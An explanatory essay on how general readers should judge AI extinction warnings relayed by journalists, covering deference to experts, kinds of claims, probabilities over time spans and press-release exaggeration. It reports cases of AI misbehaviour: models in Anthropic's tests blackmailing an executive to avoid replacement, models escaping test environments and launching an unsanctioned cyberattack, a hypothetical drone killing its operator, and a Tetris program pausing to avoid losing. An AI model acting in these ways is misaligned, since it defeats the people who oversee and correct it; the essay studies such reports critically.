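# How non-experts should weigh AI risk claims relayed by journalists and popular books

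## Why general readers depend on secondhand accounts of AI risk

AI risk refers to the harms that artificial intelligence may cause. These range from everyday failures, such as a program wrongly rejecting a loan application, to existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control over the future. Researchers and futurists debated existential risk for decades with little public attention. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement warning of extinction, signed by some of the field's best-known figures. By September 2026 the subject had reached the opinion pages, and the American public radio program On the Media was explaining it to a general audience in *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*.

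Hardly any general readers can check the technical reasoning behind claims about AI risk. In *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, an interview with Jon Kåre Time (2025), the philosopher and science journalist Vanessa Schipani argues that the news is most people's main source of knowledge about science. News and popular books offer testimony, meaning statements taken as reasons to believe what they assert. A reader who adopts an expert's view because the expert holds it, without checking the reasons, practises deference. People routinely defer to pharmacists, weather forecasters and lift inspectors. Whether they should do the same with warnings about AI is a harder question, and the answer depends partly on how the warnings were relayed.

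### From the expert to the reader

A claim about AI risk begins when an expert finds something out, for example by testing a model, or forms a judgement. The expert first states the claim in a primary source, which may be a paper, report, survey, post or full interview. A relay, which may be a journalist, an author or an outlet, then passes it on. Relays also copy from one another, so the version in a popular book may be several steps removed from the primary source.

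Numbers are especially easy to repeat in secondhand accounts. One example is p(doom), the informal name for the probability a person assigns to AI causing an existential catastrophe. The term sounds more exact than it is, because people who use it differ on which events count and over how many years.

In an invented case, a researcher writes in a paper that if companies build machines that outthink people by 2040 and safety methods stay as they are, she sees a 10 percent chance that humans will permanently lose control of those machines. She calls the figure a rough guess. On a podcast she says there is "maybe a one in ten chance this goes terribly wrong". A newspaper covers the podcast under the headline "AI has 10% chance of wiping out humanity, scientist warns". A popular book then reports that scientists expect such machines by 2040 and put the odds of extinction at one in ten. A reader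 of the book tells a friend that, according to science, there is a 10 percent chance we will all be dead by 2040.

Nobody here lied, but the claim changed at each step. The podcast left out the two conditions, and the headline replaced loss of control with extinction. The book attributed one scientist's view to several and presented her conditional claim as a forecast. The reader then mistook the date for building the machines for the date the world would end. Leaving out the conditions makes a large difference by itself. If the researcher thinks there is an even chance that both hold, the danger she described adds 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, or 5 percent, to her overall estimate. That is half the headline's figure, and extinction would be only part of it.

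Real headlines can give even less detail. The Irish Times column *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) goes on to ask whether it is worth investing in a pension, and the line beneath puts the odds of humans still existing by then at "almost 90 per cent". The tone is wry, but someone who reads only the headline sees a number, a date and a deadly outcome without learning whose estimate it is.

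Careful journalism solves only part of this problem. Time, himself a science journalist, writes that reporters often pass on claims they cannot verify and reasoning they are not competent to review, and his examples include talk of how AI might change society. Newsrooms usually settle for reporting accurately what the source said. Time draws on the media scholar Matt Carlson, who describes how quotation then becomes a form of evidence. The source makes the assertion and carries the burden of proof, so the journalist does not have to decide whether it is true. Readers of a quoted warning about AI can therefore tell that the person said it, but not whether anyone checked it.

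A researcher's job title doesn't tell readers whether the person is speaking from research. Erik Albæk and colleagues, in a study that Time describes, found that Danish newspapers' use of researchers rose sevenfold between 1961 and 2001, while the researchers moved from explaining their own results to commenting on politics and current events. The study predates the AI debate, but a p(doom) in a newspaper is the same kind of commentary. It is an opinion about the future, printed beside the same job title that would accompany a laboratory result.

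### Experts, real and reputed

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. *Experts*, by the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), takes up this question for modern laypeople. It defines an expert in a domain as someone who has more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people, and who has the skill to apply this knowledge to new questions. Experts must also meet a minimum standard, because knowing slightly more than an ignorant crowd is not enough. The paper defines an expert by reputation as someone widely believed to be an expert, rightly or wrongly.

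Press coverage can make experts prominent even when they lack the most relevant expertise. According to research that Time reviews, journalists choose experts partly because they are nearby, available at short notice and willing to state a clear opinion. One of the strongest factors is whether other journalists have used the same person before. A researcher with a vivid view on extinction can therefore become the person journalists routinely call. But German reporters covering COVID-19 tended to choose scientists with high expertise on the pandemic.

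Goldman's definition ties expertise to truth, and nobody yet knows which beliefs about an AI catastrophe are true. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) starts from the contrast between the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who estimates the chance of one at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, who thinks it is effectively zero. They cannot both be largely right, so at most one of them is an expert on this question in Goldman's strict sense. Goldman also allows a weaker sense, which covers anyone who thoroughly knows the existing evidence and what prominent researchers make of it, and both men might qualify. A newspaper reader who sees the word "expert" will seldom learn which sense applies.

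### The case for deferring, and its weak point

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) gives the classic argument that relying on others can be more rational than thinking for oneself. John Hardwig starts from things he believes without possessing the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. A layperson may not have carried out the inquiry behind an expert's claim, could perhaps never learn to, cannot assess the results and may not even understand them. Hardwig holds that the layperson can still rationally believe the claim, provided they have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons to believe it. Otherwise, a very large share of the beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew.

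Hardwig also argues that someone who tried to think independently about everything would end up with crude, untested beliefs, because life is too short to examine all the evidence. Even a lesser expert is better informed than a layperson, he says, so a patient whose doctors disagree should not read up a little and diagnose himself. Experts have to rely on others too. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting data. Many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in it.

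Other philosophers agree. Elizabeth Fricker, quoted in *Puzzles Concerning Epistemic Autonomy*, says that a person who tried to live with complete intellectual independence would be "either paranoid, or severely cognitively lacking, or deeply rationally incoherent". Neil Levy (2023), in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, holds that thinking well about testimony means thinking with others and responding intelligently to what they say.

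In Hardwig's argument, a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert add nothing to the case for the expert's claim itself. A chain of trust is therefore sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. If a columnist trusts an author who trusts a researcher whose estimate of how likely AI catastrophe is comes from a hunch, the columnist's belief rests on very little evidence.

The weak point in relying on experts is that a reader who cannot judge their reasons seems unable to judge the experts either. Hardwig largely concedes this. He says a layperson who asks the right questions may catch a few quacks, but only the more obvious ones, and that confirming a suspicion about one's doctor would generally take a doctor's knowledge. Laypeople can ask other experts, as patients do when they want the name of a good cardiologist, but then they depend on those experts too. The philosopher Thomas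 Grundmann, in a chapter also called *Experts*, argues that using agreement among experts as a test is circular, because laypeople must already know who the experts are.

Goldman thinks Hardwig was too quick to treat the layperson's trust as blind. A juror who did not see the crime can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and how good the witness's eyesight is. Similarly, a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion may have other reasons to think the expert's are good. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could provide such reasons, including the expert's track record, but he claims only that novices can judge experts this way, not that it is easy.

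Grundmann is more pessimistic about most of those tests and relies on institutions instead. He argues that laypeople should accept the members of a properly working science as experts in a minimal sense, and then follow the consensus among them. His conditions for "properly working" include open competition, rewards for critical thinking, and independence from outside interests. This approach works well for climate change. People can know, without understanding atmospheric physics, that there is a discipline of climate science and that its members widely agree that human emissions are a significant cause of warming. The argument for deference therefore survives the objection, but it is only as strong as readers' means of identifying the right experts, and those means vary by subject.

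### Why AI risk is a hard case

For AI risk, Grundmann's route is mostly unavailable, because no settled discipline covers the question. Computer science trains people to build and test AI systems. Whether a far more capable machine would escape human control, and how governments and rival companies would behave in the meantime, are partly questions for economists, historians, political scientists and philosophers. *Making AI Inevitable*, by the political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini (2025), describes the "AI expert community" to which politicians defer as an overlapping set of computer scientists, technology leaders and think-tank researchers. It examines a question that comes before risk, which is whether artificial general intelligence, a machine that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks, will transform society at all. It finds that the camps divide mainly over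 matters that experiments can't settle, such as how far back in history to look for trends and whether technological progress will accelerate, hold steady or stall. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google in 2023 over his fears about the technology, has said that he is "mildly depressed" and that the split between optimists and pessimists comes down to temperament.

Less than two weeks after the 2023 extinction statement, UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced that scientists and experts had declared AI a threat on a par with nuclear war. Fisher and Severini point out that the field was divided and that he presented one side's view as the view of the whole field.

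People who are skilled at building AI may not know the arguments about its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey in which many highly skilled machine-learning researchers had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, and the least familiar were also the least worried. This could be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who already worry are more likely to learn them, so a reader cannot simply side with whoever has read more.

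Medicine also has the advantage of past cases to count. When a surgeon says that an operation carries a 2 percent risk of death, the figure is based on the outcomes of past patients. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) call such a set of comparable past cases a reference class, and argue that extinction through AI has none. Some unprecedented risks can still be estimated. No human has seen a civilisation-ending asteroid strike, but astronomers can estimate the odds of one because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as size rises. Estimates of extinction through AI have neither past cases nor a physical model to draw on, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe them as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

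Zachary Freitas Groff (2023) tried to estimate the risk from reference classes, or sets of comparable cases. Depending on how he chose and combined them, his starting estimate for human extinction through AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He takes this as a case for concern that does not rest on speculation. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that comparisons with animal extinctions or the industrial revolution are no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The exercise does seem to give some reason not to dismiss the danger, but it can't help a reader decide where in that range the risk lies. The lack of a known frequency doesn't make the risk small either, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves grant that it may be too late by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential threat.

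Many of the people who know the most capable systems best also have a financial interest in them, because they work for the companies that sell them. Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse deference to an expert with a stake in the outcome. He observes that such suspicions matter more among outsiders, who can only accept or reject a biased person's argument, than among colleagues who can test it. Critics pressed this point in September 2026. Mark O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, charged that apocalyptic ideas feed the hype around AI and help the industry attract investment. Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it.

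It is fair to suspect people with a stake in AI, but that stake can bias them in either direction. A company can profit from seeming to have a world-changing technology, and also from regulators thinking the technology is safe. The investor Marc Andreessen, who has money in AI himself, has accused some of those raising alarms of wanting rules that would shut out their competitors. Hinton, by contrast, gave up his job at Google. A speaker's stake is a reason to give their claims less weight, but not to believe the opposite. A reader who dismissed every insider would be left with people who have seen less of the systems.

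When experts are divided and can't be ranked, Hardwig advises people to suspend belief or, where that won't do, to admit that their belief has no rational basis. Suspending belief is less comfortable with AI than with quarks, because people have to vote, choose careers and, as The Irish Times had it, decide about a pension. Hugh Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained that media coverage leaves the public "uncomfortably short on answers". Before settling for no answer, a reader can ask whether the relay is faithful to what the expert said, whether that expert deserves trust on this point, and what experts as a group think. It helps to take these questions in order, since there is little point in investigating an expert who never made the claim.

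## Establishing what exactly is being claimed

Many reported warnings can never be proved false. "AI could kill us all" may have been true when someone said it, even if people are still here in a thousand years. So before deciding whether to believe a warning, a reader has to restate it as a claim that events could prove right or wrong.

In September 2026, Axios quoted Evan Hubinger as saying that AI could kill everyone, and then: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Hubinger leads research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. His claim has two parts, an event, "By September 2036, AI will have killed every human being", and his credence, or degree of belief, that it will happen, which is above 10 percent. Anyone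 can check today whether he gave that figure, but whether the event will happen may remain unsettled until 2036. Even then, survival wouldn't refute him, because someone who puts a risk at 10 percent thinks survival is much more likely.

### Six kinds of claim

It helps to sort a claim by kind before looking at its details. An experimental result is a finding about what a system did under conditions that researchers set up. It can show that a behaviour is possible, and researchers can learn what causes the behaviour by varying one condition at a time. It does not show how often the behaviour will occur in ordinary use, which depends on how often the same conditions arise. The physicist and science communicator Edwar Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, adds that a stress test can expose a dangerous mechanism without giving an estimate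 of the chance of extinction.

An observed incident is something that happened in the world, whether or not anyone planned it. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that models under internal testing at Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unsanctioned actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. One such case is enough to show that this can happen, but even a long list of cases doesn't show how often it happens. Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphael Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, cite a public database of over 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Calculating a risk per use from that count would require knowing how many uses there were, and the count itself depends on how hard people look for cases.

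A trend extrapolation extends a measured trend into the future. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, records how long human experts need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. If that length keeps growing, a forecaster can project how models will do on similar tasks in two years, assuming that whatever drove the growth continues. The projection can't show when a catastrophe would happen. Davila Montenegro argues that the forecaster would also need a causal model of how the ability leads to the harm, which the benchmark doesn't contain.

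An elicited probability is the number someone gives when asked how likely something is. It is good evidence of what that person believes, but it is not a measured frequency. The wording of the question can also change the answer. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question specified humans losing control of advanced AI.

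Illustrative scenarios are stories about how things might go. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) includes an unstoppable disease designed by AI and an Earth turned into paper clip factories, and it calls the paper clips a thought experiment. A good scenario shows that a route to disaster is coherent, which lets engineers try to block it, but it doesn't show how likely that route is. Detail can mislead readers because each addition makes a story more vivid but less likely. For example, an AI that designs a deadly virus and releases it in 2029 can't be more probable than an AI that designs a deadly virus.

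A policy demand is a claim about what someone should do. The 2023 extinction statement is an example: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Michigan Public (2023) introduced it as a warning that AI "poses an existential threat to humanity". Signing the statement implies that the risk is worth spending effort on, but the statement gives no probability or date, so someone who puts the risk at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent could both sign it. The same is true of the July 2026 letter, reported by Nolan, in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for tools to slow down automated AI development.

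One speaker may mix several kinds of claim. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, wrote a thread that combined incidents (models that had hacked their way out of test environments), a report of what AI developers believe, and a warning that extinction could come within a few years. A reader should assess these separately, since the incidents are a matter of record but the warning is not.

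### Event, time span, conditions and strength

Once the kind of claim is clear, the reader still has to establish four details. Of these, retellings most often blur the event. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), describes "doom" as a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe. Grey and Segerie offer a usable scale. Its lowest level covers harms to individuals or a locality, such as a biased hiring program or a regional power cut. They call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10 percent of the world's population but leaves recovery possible, and they include mass unemployment that destabilises whole economies. The highest level is existential risk, from which humanity could never recover.

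One person's risk estimate can be several times higher for one event than for another. *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024), in the science magazine Undark, reports two estimates from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster. He put the chance that AI will kill everyone at about 20 percent, and the chance of some sort of catastrophe, possibly one that doesn't kill everyone, at about 70 percent. A journalist could truthfully print either figure as his estimate of "AI catastrophe".

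The time span is the period within which the event is supposed to happen. Conditions are the "if" clauses, such as "if development continues unimpeded". Strength is how likely the speaker thinks the event is. "Could" means only that it is possible, "will probably" means that its likelihood is above 50 percent, and "will" means that there is hardly any doubt. If Hubinger's figure is not far above 10 percent, it fits "could" and contradicts "will probably".

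The table shows the four elements for Kokotajlo's answer and for statements Axios quoted in September 2026, after researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, had just joined its board, and Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people.

| Speaker | Event | Time span | Condition | Strength |
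|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, on what people building AI believe | AI kills everyone | by the end of the decade | none stated | "could" |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | next ten years | none stated | above 10 percent |
| Marks | extinction or similarly bad outcomes | next few years | none stated | "could" |
| Christiano | permanent loss of control | none stated | superintelligence without more robust alignment | expects that it will happen |
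| Christiano | most people die | none stated | control is already lost | "could" |
| Amodei | things go "really, really badly" | none stated | none stated | 25 percent |
| Kokotajlo | AI kills everyone | none stated | none stated | about 20 percent |

Christiano made two claims of different strength, and a headline that merged them would make it seem that he expects most people to die. Amodei describes the event so loosely that two readers looking back in 2040 could disagree about whether it had happened. Coxon's claim is about what other people believe, so a survey of AI developers could show it to be false even if AI does turn out to be deadly.

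People who repeat a claim may also leave out a condition it depends on. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'* reports that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and was worried about future systems that could improve themselves, but many headlines left this out. A reader who applies the "more than 10 percent" figure to the chatbot on their phone is therefore thinking of the wrong system.

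### The Air Force drone

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, the society's report by Tim Robinson and Stephen Bridgewater, described "one simulated test" of an AI-enabled drone. The drone's task was to find and destroy missile sites, and a human gave the final yes or no. It earned points for destroying sites, so a "no" kept it from earning them. "It killed the operator," Hamilton said. Trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

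Vice ran the story under the headline "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test", and Channel 4 found similar headlines at Insider and Fox News. Social media posts sometimes left out that it was a simulation. The fact-check *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (Full Fact, 2023) examines one widely shared tweet that described the attack as something an Air Force drone had done, and mentioned a simulation only in the attached screenshot.

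On 2 June the society published a correction, which Christiana Dillard (2023) reproduces in *AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation*. In it, Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke", that the story was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never tested a weaponised AI in this way, in reality or in simulation. He added that nobody would need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. Vice changed its headline.

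The press had reported an illustrative scenario as an experimental result. A real test would have shown that a particular system, trained in a particular way, had found this solution by itself. The thought experiment shows only that Hamilton considered such an outcome plausible. His point about badly chosen rewards may still be right, but it needs other evidence, and some exists. Paul Scharre, a former soldier who writes on military AI, told DefenseScoop (*What the Pentagon can learn*, 2023) about a program that learned Tetris by earning rewards. It learned to pause the game just before the last brick fell, so that it could never lose. Scharre stressed that such programs take their instructions too literally, and that it is rare for them to understand the situation and turn on their controllers.

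A reader who compared Vice's headline with the society's report on the first day would have found that they matched, because the mistake was in the primary source. The details missing from the report were a better clue. Someone describing a real test can usually say which system it involved, how many times they ran it and how often the drone attacked. Robinson and Bridgewater's account tells a story but includes none of this information. Scharre's first reaction was to ask what had actually happened.

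### Anthropic's blackmail tests

The experiments in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025, did take place, but it is harder to establish what they imply. Researchers gave 16 models from several companies the role of "Alex", an AI agent that oversees email at a fictional firm and can send messages without human approval. In the main version, they instructed Alex to serve American interests. Alex then learned from the emails that the firm was moving to a global outlook, that an executive named Kyle would replace Alex that afternoon with a system sharing the new outlook, and that Kyle was having an affair.

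The researchers also made blackmail the only option that seemed likely to work, though nobody told the models to use it. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. The team had also repeatedly revised the prompts to make two of Anthropic's own models more likely to misbehave.

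Each model went through the scenario 100 times. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 percent and GPT-4o in 15 percent. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never did with the original prompt, but did in 12 percent of runs after a small addition to it. Twelve of the 16 models blackmailed him in more than half of their runs. When the researchers removed the conflict over goals and left only the threat of replacement, Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed him in 86 percent of runs, while GPT-4.1 dropped to about zero. With both the threat and the conflict removed, no model blackmailed anyone.

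VentureBeat put a blackmail rate of up to 96 percent in its headline, although its article immediately explained that the companies were simulated. Another outlet's headline was *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*. "Most" is accurate for the main scenario, but "will" turns a result from special conditions into a prediction about models in general. DESIblitz opened by suggesting that AI systems "may be acting more like rogue employees than reliable tools", which is a claim about ordinary use. Fortune (2025) did better by telling readers that the tests had limited the models' choices.

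Those limits matter because 96 percent is the rate of blackmail given that a model is already in this situation. Getting a rate for ordinary use would require multiplying it by how often models end up in such a situation, which nobody has measured. If that happened in one of every 100,000 deployments, there would be about one blackmail attempt per 100,000 deployments, or nearly a hundred in ten million. The tests therefore support neither "AI blackmails people 96 percent of the time" nor "this could never matter." The runs without a threat or a conflict don't establish the rate for ordinary use either, since no blackmail in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent for that model.

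The tests do support the claim that safety training had not given these models a firm rule against blackmail. Adding a short list of prohibitions, including one against using personal affairs as leverage, cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate only from 96 to 37 percent. It is harder to tell whether the artificial setting raised or lowered the rates. Anthropic concedes that placing the affair and the shutdown so close together may have nudged the models into using everything they had been given. But when researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it said the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of those in which it said it was in a test. This comparison is only suggestive, because a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

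When Anthropic published the tests in mid-2025, it knew of no such behaviour in real use. Models have since taken harmful actions outside their test environments, in the break-ins of 2026, but those incidents involved a different behaviour and don't show how often models blackmail people in real use.

### Comparing probabilities over different time spans

Nolan described the 10 percent from the 2022 survey as close to Hubinger's figure. But Hubinger was talking about the next ten years, and Nolan's article gives no time span for the survey's figure. A missing time span can matter more than the percentages themselves.

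Suppose one expert puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent within ten years, and another puts it at 5 percent within a hundred years. In a headline the first looks twice as worried as the second. To compare them, assume that the risk is the same every year and call it *r*. The chance of surviving *n* years in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, so the chance *P* of extinction at some point in those years is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Solving for the yearly risk gives:

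*r* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*)

The first expert's yearly risk is 1 − 0.90^(1/10), or about 1.05 percent. The second's is 1 − 0.95^(1/100), or about 0.05 percent, roughly a twentieth of the first. If the first expert's yearly risk lasted for a century, it would add up to a 65 percent chance of extinction, compared with the second expert's 5 percent.

The assumption of constant risk may well be wrong. Hubinger's view doesn't fit it, since he thinks today's models pose little risk and fears systems that don't exist yet. On a view like his, the yearly risk would start low and jump when such systems arrive, and it might fall again if safety methods worked. A probability can also express doubt about what sort of world we live in. Someone might think there is a 10 percent chance that advanced AI is bound to kill us within the decade, and otherwise no danger. That person's figure for the century would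 also be 10 percent, not the 65 percent that constant risk would imply.

A century includes its first decade, so anyone who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10 percent must put the chance within a hundred years at 10 percent or more. The two experts therefore disagree by at least a factor of two over either period, however the risk varies from year to year, while the factor of twenty depends on the assumption about how it varies.

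### Signs that a claim has changed

A date the speaker never gave is one of the easier signs to spot. Coxon's warning ran to the end of the decade and Hubinger's to about 2036, while Marks spoke of the next few years. Axios introduced all three as warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". Raw Story's *AI whistleblowers sound blaring alarm for end-of-decade doom* (2026) then cited Axios and gave all three the same deadline, which cut Hubinger's ten years to about four. Headlines can also omit the time span. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026) gives it only in the article itself.

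The word "could" deserves attention because a headline that drops it turns a possibility into a prediction. Adding it to a probability also makes the claim unclear, as in PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026). Taken literally, that means a more than 10 percent chance of AI being able to kill everyone, which is a weaker claim than Hubinger's. The headline also put the phrase in quotation marks, although it was a paraphrase.

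Readers should also be wary when a report replaces a named person with a group. In *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, T.M. Brown (2026) attributed the claim that AI could exterminate humanity within the decade to "people in the artificial intelligence industry", which could mean three people or most of the workforce. A story told like an experiment may be a hypothetical scenario if it doesn't name the system or give the number of runs.

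Journalists can also weaken a claim when they relay it. An Associated Press report, published by a North Carolina television station as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), said Coxon had warned that "some developers" believe AI "could threaten human life". He had written that "the people building AI" believe it could "kill us all". Faulty cars also threaten human life, so a reader who saw only the summary could agree with it without learning that Coxon meant extinction.

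## Checking a news report against its source

Readers who compared the Associated Press summary with Coxon's own words could see that the summary had softened them. That comparison shows what Coxon said but not whether he is right, and a news report is weaker evidence that he is right than it looks.

### What reporters check

When journalists call an article accurate, they usually mean that it matches what the source told them. In *Let's change how we report truth in science journalism* (2014), the journalism scholar Sharon Dunwoody calls this reliability and distinguishes it from validity, which is whether the source's claim is likely to be true. She gives the example of an engineering firm that announces solar panels able to capture four times as much energy as ordinary ones. A reporter probably has neither the skill nor the time to work through the research literature, so the article will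 repeat what the firm announced. The article can therefore be accurate even if the panels don't work.

Reporters who go further risk accusations of bias from editors and readers. Jeremy Laurance, a medical journalist quoted in Discover, argued that a reporter's job is to tell accurately what people have said, "not to second guess whether what is said is right". The Discover writer who quoted him called this lazy. It is also convenient because, as Carlson observed, a quotation can take the place of verification. Time cites research finding that journalists often rely on a source without verifying it, as long as nothing contradicts it. In Britain, national newspapers have quoted "experts" who had false credentials, sent in AI-generated quotes or did not exist.

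A reporter can't challenge a scientist's claims the way another scientist could. *Social Epistemology as a New Paradigm for Journalism and Media Studies*, by Godler, Reich and Miller, says that most journalists have only social means of judging an expert, such as the impression the person makes. It argues that reporters could still do more than they do, using the example of Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system. Officials and an Israeli expert said that it intercepted most rockets, but an MIT expert put the success rate extremely low. Reporters could have noticed that the Israeli expert never answered the MIT expert's argument about impossible interception angles, and that he had long worked with the industry that built the system. They could also have phoned independent specialists or looked at how much damage the rockets did. According to the paper, most Israeli journalists missed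 these clues.

A reporter covering a warning about an AI catastrophe can check who employs the expert, what the main objection is and how the expert answers it, even though the catastrophe hasn't happened and there is no damage to inspect. An article that includes these details gives the reader some sign that the reporter checked.

How much of this a reader should take on trust depends partly on a philosophical dispute about testimony. Non-reductionists, as Godler and colleagues describe them, hold that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason for doubt, much as they rely on their own memory. Reductionists think testimony is too unreliable for that and want at least a minimal check first. The non-reductionist rule seems fine for deciding whether a named person said the words in quotation marks, because that person can complain in public if the quotation is wrong.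 It works less well for how strongly the headline and opening sentences state a claim, because research on health news already gives readers a reason for doubt there.

### Where exaggeration enters

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases on health-related research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the scientific papers behind them and the 668 resulting news stories. Coders looked for three kinds of exaggeration: causal claims based on correlations, results from animals or cells applied to people, and more direct advice to readers than the paper gave. They rated the causal claims on a seven-step scale, which ranks "drinking wine increases cancer risk" above "drinking wine might increase cancer risk", and both above "drinking wine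 is associated with increased cancer rates". A press release or story counted as exaggerated if it went beyond the paper.

Between 33 and 40 percent of the press releases exaggerated the research, depending on the kind of exaggeration. When a release overstated a causal claim, 81 percent of the news stories based on it did too, compared with 18 percent when the release kept to the paper. Much of what looks like journalistic hype was therefore already in the university's press release. Scientists are partly responsible too, since they usually help draft and approve these releases.

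Two later studies repeated the comparison. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) covered 534 press releases from journals such as The Lancet, Nature and Science. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) covered releases from the same 20 universities in 2014 and 2015. The table gives the share of news stories whose claims went beyond the paper's.

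| Press releases | Kind of exaggeration | Stories exaggerated when the release was | Stories exaggerated when the release was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, 2011 | Correlation to cause | 81% | 18% |
| Universities, 2011 | Animals to people | 86% | 10% |
| Universities, 2011 | Advice | 58% | 17% |
| Journals, 2011 | Correlation to cause | 80% | 26% |
| Journals, 2011 | Advice | 46% | 25% |
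| Universities, 2014–15 | Correlation to cause | 82% | 16% |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Animals to people | 72% | 9% |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Advice | 49% | 60% |

The result for causal claims hardly changed, but the result for advice did not hold. Bratton and colleagues suspect that their definition of exaggerated advice was the reason. If a study linked chocolate to less disease and a journalist sensibly added that nobody should overindulge, the coders had to count that advice as exaggeration because the paper hadn't mentioned it.

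These comparisons don't prove that press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Some papers may be easy to overstate, so that a press officer and a journalist each exaggerate them independently. To test for cause, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, randomly assigned 312 press releases from nine British press offices to four groups. For one group, they suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence. For another, they suggested a sentence saying whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group received both suggestions, and the control group received only a trivial synonym change. The press offices could refuse any suggestion. The team then coded 2,257 news items without knowing which group each came from.

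The trial's randomised comparison showed little difference. Headlines matched the evidence in 56 percent of news items where the team had tried to adjust the press release's wording, and in 52 percent where it had not. One reason is that many press offices were already writing cautiously, so the releases in the different groups were similar. The gap was far larger when the team compared the releases as issued. Headlines matched the evidence in 60 percent of items if the release's headline did, and in 32 percent if it didn't. This second comparison isn't randomised, so it has the same weakness as the earlier studies, although in this case journalists are at least known to work from press releases.

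Adams and colleagues also tracked whether statements about cause and effect, most of them caveats, carried over from press releases to news items. Such statements appeared in 20 percent of news items when the press release contained one, and in under 1 percent when it didn't. So a journalist will usually drop a caveat of this kind, and will almost never add one that the source left out. A reader who sees no caveat in a news story can't conclude that the scientists gave none.

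Press offices did not seem to lose coverage by being cautious. In the trial, careful releases got into the news about as often as the others, and in both British university samples exaggerated releases were no more likely to get coverage than sober ones. But a Dutch replication, summarised by Bratton and colleagues, found that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

### From health news to AI news

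These percentages describe particular kinds of overstatement about peer-reviewed health research, most of it British, so they don't transfer to AI. But the working conditions behind them are also common in AI reporting, where reporters are often short of time and writing from text the source supplied, on matters they can't judge. The overstatements have counterparts in AI coverage too. Some headlines about Anthropic's blackmail experiments presented a contrived test as ordinary use, which is a lot like presenting a result in mice as a result about people.

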